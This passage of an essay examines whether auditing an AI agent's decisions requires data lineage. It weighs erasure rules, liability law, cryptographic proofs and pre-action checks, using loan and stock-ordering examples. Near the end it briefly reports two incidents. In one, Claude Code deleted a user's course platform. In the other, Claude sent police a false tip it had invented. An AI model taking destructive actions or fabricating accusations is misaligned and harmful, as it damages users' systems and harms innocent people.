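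Key deletion can also fail if the software can recalculate the deleted key. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, the software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole group of events, so deleting one event's key achieves nothing. The company has to destroy the group's key, after finding another way to protect any other events it still needs. It also has to find every backup of the group's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies the GDPR.

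The safest design is probably to keep the income in a separate store that allows deletion and put only a commitment in the log. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, uses hash commitments for sensitive values so that its log doesn't accumulate personal data. The company can later reveal a value and prove that it is the original, but only while a copy of the value exists.

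### What an auditor can check after erasure

Suppose the lender eventually deletes the applicant's income and the secret that opens its commitment, and removes every link between the log and her name. The audit questions would then have these answers:

| Audit question | What may survive | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | It read an income field | Whose income it was |
| Which version? | A version number | The €3,000 |
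| Where did it come from? | The run of the faulty program | The credit agency's report about her |
| Did it change the decision? | The result of any test the lender has already run | The chance to run a new test |

Even this may be too much to keep. If the log records that an agent refused a loan at 09:14 on a certain day, and the lender still has a copy of the refusal letter, the two together identify the applicant. The lender might have to remove the exact time or the whole description of the event from the log. The EDPB acknowledges that an entry anonymised in this way loses its meaning and remains only so that the other entries can still pass verification.

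Before the data expires, the lender can therefore search for every income that the faulty program wrote, run the agent again with the correct figures, and tell the people whose result changes. It can then delete the incomes and keep totals, such as the number of affected applicants and reversed refusals. If it deletes the incomes first, it may still be able to count the applicants whose records the program touched, but it can no longer find out which of them should have received a loan.

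## Is lineage really a precondition for an audit?

The lender can find out which refusals were wrong only if it still has the incomes the agent read and the history that shows they were false. Some researchers and software companies make the broader claim that nobody can properly audit an agent's decision without lineage.

### Four explanations for one order

A month after the purchasing agent ordered 1,188 parts, the live database shows 1,200 in stock. Without any history, at least four explanations fit:

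| What happened | Was the agent's decision sound? | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| The shelf really held 12 pieces, and a delivery has arrived since | Yes | Nothing |
| The copying job counted boxes as pieces | Yes | The job |
| A clerk mistyped the count | Yes | The entry form |
| The agent read 1,200 and ordered anyway | No | The agent |

If the auditor knows that the agent read 12, they can rule out the last explanation. If they also know where the 12 came from, they can rule out all but one of the others. Knowing neither, they can't tell a bad decision from a sound decision based on bad data, so they can't say who was at fault or what to repair.

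Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, call provenance "the necessary condition for responsible agentic AI". They are academics, and their provenance covers the whole system, including the people who built and run it. They measure how much a party contributed to a harm by comparing two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if someone had neutralised that party's decisions)

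In the invented replays of the stock case, the agent ordered in 96% of runs with the false count and 3% with the true one, so the false count raised the order rate by 93 percentage points. Replays can't show where the false count came from, but lineage traces it to the copying job and the team that owns that job.

Hu and colleagues weaken their own claim, however, by conceding that a list of who maintains each component is enough to identify the responsible parties. An auditor would then need provenance to divide responsibility, but not to find someone who bears it. The paper's experiments don't settle the matter either. Hu and colleagues trained monitoring programs to predict a run's failure from its early steps, and the programs did much better than chance, but a step that predicts failure need not cause it.

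Other supporters have a commercial interest in it. Dutton, who founded and runs the lineage software company Solidatus, argues in *The EU AI Act deadline has moved, but data lineage can’t wait* that companies must build lineage first to get AI governance right. His legal argument rests on the AI Act's rules for training data, not on the records an agent reads at work. He also warns of fines of up to 7% of global revenue, but that is the maximum for banned uses of AI. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran, who work for the consultancy Thoughtworks, give a maximum of 3% for breaches of the record-keeping rules.

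### Saving what the agent saw

A company could skip lineage and save everything the model received when it made the decision. The saved text would contain the 12, so the auditor would know what the agent read and usually which version. The auditor could also use the saved text to replay the run.

Some calls for provenance would require little more than this. For agents in power grids, robots and communication networks, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends one recoverable chain from the user's request and the retrieved data to the final action. It compares this with existing rules for vehicle software. In the stock case, that chain would start with the figure of 12 and leave out the job that wrote it.

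Lineage software alone would do worse because, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out, OpenLineage works at a coarser level than an agent's calls to its model and tools. A company that can keep only one kind of record should therefore save the context.

The saved context still doesn't show why the field held 12. An auditor can sometimes find out by asking the people who run the database, which works best while they remember the incident and nobody has changed the program. But their answer would explain only this order, whereas the auditor could use the job's history to find every other part it miscounted.

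### Looking for patterns in the outcomes

An auditor can also ignore the records and study many decisions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes this as treating the system as a black box with visible inputs and outputs. It cites a 1991 study of car sales in which women and minorities were offered worse prices than white men even when they all negotiated the same way.

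Patterns sometimes reveal a cause too. Suppose the copying job miscounted several hundred parts that morning that were all at their target stock. A part with 600 pieces in boxes of 50 would have shown a count of 12, and the agent would have ordered 588. Each unneeded order would equal the true stock minus the number of boxes. With fifty such orders, an analyst could work out without lineage that something had counted boxes as pieces.

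With only one order, the same idea would be a guess. A bank that wants to know why its agent approved one $2.4 million letter of credit may have no comparable decisions to study. Even a clear pattern can leave the cause unknown. Kroll and colleagues discuss an experiment which showed that changing a user's gender affected which job advertisements the user saw, but which could not identify the mechanism.

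### Making a company pay whatever the cause

A person who wants compensation may not need to explain the record. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, the airline refused to honour it, and the customer took the airline to a tribunal and won. According to *why content teams are quietly becoming risk managers* (2026), an article by the marketing company Contently, the tribunal held the airline responsible regardless of how or where the information arose. Contently attributes the error to outdated guidance, but the customer's claim did not depend on that explanation.

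EU law is moving partly in this direction. The EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that software, including AI, counts as a product from 9 December 2026. Its makers are then liable for the damage it causes even if they were not at fault. Member states still have to pass their own laws, and five days before the deadline Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament.

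These rules don't cover every loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand becomes liable for harm to people, but not for financial losses. The 1,188 unneeded parts are a financial loss. ActuIA also reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses from its AI agent.

Product liability also brings back the problem of telling a bad decision from a sound decision based on bad data, which lineage is supposed to solve. Suppose a faulty sensor program records a spoiled batch of vaccine as cold, an agent releases the batch, and a patient falls ill. The agent's seller can reply that the agent worked properly and the warehouse's data was wrong. The patient then needs evidence to show which was at fault. A rule like the one in the Air Canada case avoids this problem because it holds the deployer responsible for both the agent and the data.

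Legislators haven't agreed on a general rule of that kind:

- **EU.** Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.
- **United States.** Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses them.

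Hu and colleagues argue for provenance by objecting to the withdrawn proposal, which would have let courts presume fault in some cases. They say a presumption of fault can't work when harm comes from how several components interact. A rule that imposes liability regardless of fault doesn't have this problem.

Strict liability might lead companies to keep lineage voluntarily, since a company that pays for every bad record has a reason to find its source. But liability works only when somebody notices the harm. An applicant who is told her income was too low may never suspect the lender misrecorded it, so she won't sue.

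### Proving that the lender followed its own rules

Kroll and colleagues wanted organisations to be able to prove that they apply the same rules to everyone, even when the rules and the data are secret. For the loan applicant, their method would work like this:

1. Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its decision procedure.
2. For each application, the lender publishes commitments to the inputs and to the decision.
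3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof. Anyone can use this to check that the committed procedure produces that decision from those inputs, without learning what they are.
4. If the applicant challenges the refusal, a court can order the lender to reveal the procedure and the inputs, and check that they match the commitments.

This would help the applicant, because the lender couldn't later claim that it had used her true income of €36,000. But the proof would be just as valid for the false €3,000, because it shows that the lender followed its procedure, not that the inputs were true.

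Adding a proof for the program that wrote the income wouldn't catch the error, because the program ran as written. To catch it, someone would have had to specify in advance that the annual figure should be twelve times the monthly one.

The method also depends on saving the inputs. Kroll and colleagues warn that a program may behave differently between runs if it reads "a database with rapidly changing records". They therefore require the system to capture everything it reads as an explicit input.

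For an agent, the "procedure" is a language model and its instructions, which is much harder to prove things about than a fixed formula. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that can prove that a committed model produced an output from a given input. But *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a lighter method, reports that such proofs take minutes per query and much more computing power for large language models. Proofs are already practical for simpler processes. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applied commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to government surveillance and found them efficient enough for the whole US federal judiciary.

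### Checking records before the agent acts

Preventing the harm would be better than explaining it afterwards. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran would put a gate between incoming data and the agent. Records that fail a check would go into a queue for a person to review, and the agent would report that it has no current data.

For doubtful records, they suggest a score based on signs such as freshness, completeness and consistency. The agent would act alone only above a threshold, such as 85%, and otherwise ask a person. They admit that nobody has settled how to calculate such a score, and advise companies to start by sending every failed check to a person.

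The false count of 12 would have passed simple checks. A stricter rule could hold any count that falls by 99% without a matching sale, and would have stopped the order. The reviewer would then still have to find out why the count fell, which is the third audit question, although it is easier to answer within minutes than a month later.

Better checks also change which cases reach an auditor, because more of the remaining harmful actions will involve records that looked fine. A company with good checks should have fewer incidents to audit, but they may be harder to explain without lineage.

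### Who acts on the evidence?

Even complete records don't make a company answer for what its agent did. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold systems accountable. One is that disclosure may achieve nothing if nobody has the power to act on it, and another is that an organisation can release so much material that the important part is hard to find. For example, a lender could technically answer the loan applicant's questions with the full history of a 40,000-row table.

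*Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Kroll and colleagues similarly doubt that most people could review a computer's decision about them, even with its full provenance. In the Horizon cases, the Post Office could request the archived data but often didn't.

This is a good objection to relying on lineage alone, but it doesn't make lineage unnecessary, because even a regulator with full powers can't trace a figure whose history is gone. It does weaken one argument for paying for lineage. Hu and colleagues respond to complaints about the cost of provenance by arguing that the real obstacle to using agents is a lack of trust, which provenance would build. Ananny and Crawford, however, found little good evidence that transparency builds trust.

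Lineage could also help a company shift the blame. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), Google argued in a German court that its AI merely conveyed what other people had written, and lost. A company with good lineage could make the same argument in much more detail and name the supplier whose record was wrong.

An article on AIhub warns that blaming the machine hides the decisions people made about its permissions and deployment. Blaming the data can hide them too. In the stock case, the lineage graph leads from the order to the copying job, but it doesn't include the manager who let an agent buy 1,188 parts because of a single number.

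The formula from Hu and colleagues doesn't remove this problem, because the result depends on which decision the auditor neutralises:

- Suppose the auditor replaces the agent with a careful human buyer who sees the same 12 and the same target. The buyer would probably order too, so the team that runs the agent contributed almost nothing.
- Suppose the auditor instead removes the team's decision to let the agent order without approval. If a manager would have stopped every such order, the team contributed 0.96, slightly more than the false count did.

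An audit should therefore cover permissions and approvals as well as data. *Operational Identity* (2026) describes a proposal by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian for a tamper-evident ledger that links technical provenance to governance records, where such decisions could appear. Lineage can also expose a false excuse. If outsiders had the history of Amazon's wiki page, for example, they could check whether it was outdated.

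### What the audit is for

Whether an auditor needs lineage depends on what the audit is meant to achieve:

| Purpose | Does the auditor need lineage? | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Usually not, if one company is responsible for both the agent and the data | Air Canada's chatbot |
| Repair | Yes, if a record was at fault and the agent is to keep its job | Cloudflare's outage |
| Punishment | Yes, if the accusation rests on a record; otherwise it may help | The Horizon convictions |
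| Compliance | Only if the rule requires it | Dun & Bradstreet Austria |

The Air Canada customer was compensated without anyone tracing the chatbot's answer. Lineage becomes more useful afterwards, if the company that paid wants to recover the money from whoever supplied the bad record. It is also useful when the law covers only defects in the agent, as in the vaccine example.

Cloudflare's engineers could end the outage once they knew which file was bad, but to prevent another one they also had to trace the file back to the permission change.

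One way to repair a system without lineage is to take the decision away from the agent. After Claude Code deleted his course platform, Alexey Grigorev began running all Terraform commands himself. This guards against a wrong state file, wherever it came from, as long as he notices it, but he now has to do the work. Tracing lineage also won't find the cause if no record was at fault, as when Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that it had made up.

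**Punishment.** The Horizon convictions rested on shortfalls that a bug or a remote change could have created, so a fair verdict required the history of the accounts. An employee accused on the basis of an AI agent's records would need the same protection. But the agent's permissions and the company's internal warnings might be enough to prove that a company recklessly gave an agent too much power.

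**Compliance.** A company could provide most of the explanation required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* from a saved copy of the inputs and the procedure, without tracing every figure to its source. But the European Central Bank expects banks to have lineage for their main risk figures, so a bank without it fails that part of the review even if every figure is correct. The AI Act's logging duties have not started, so no case yet shows how much lineage authorities will expect from companies that run agents.
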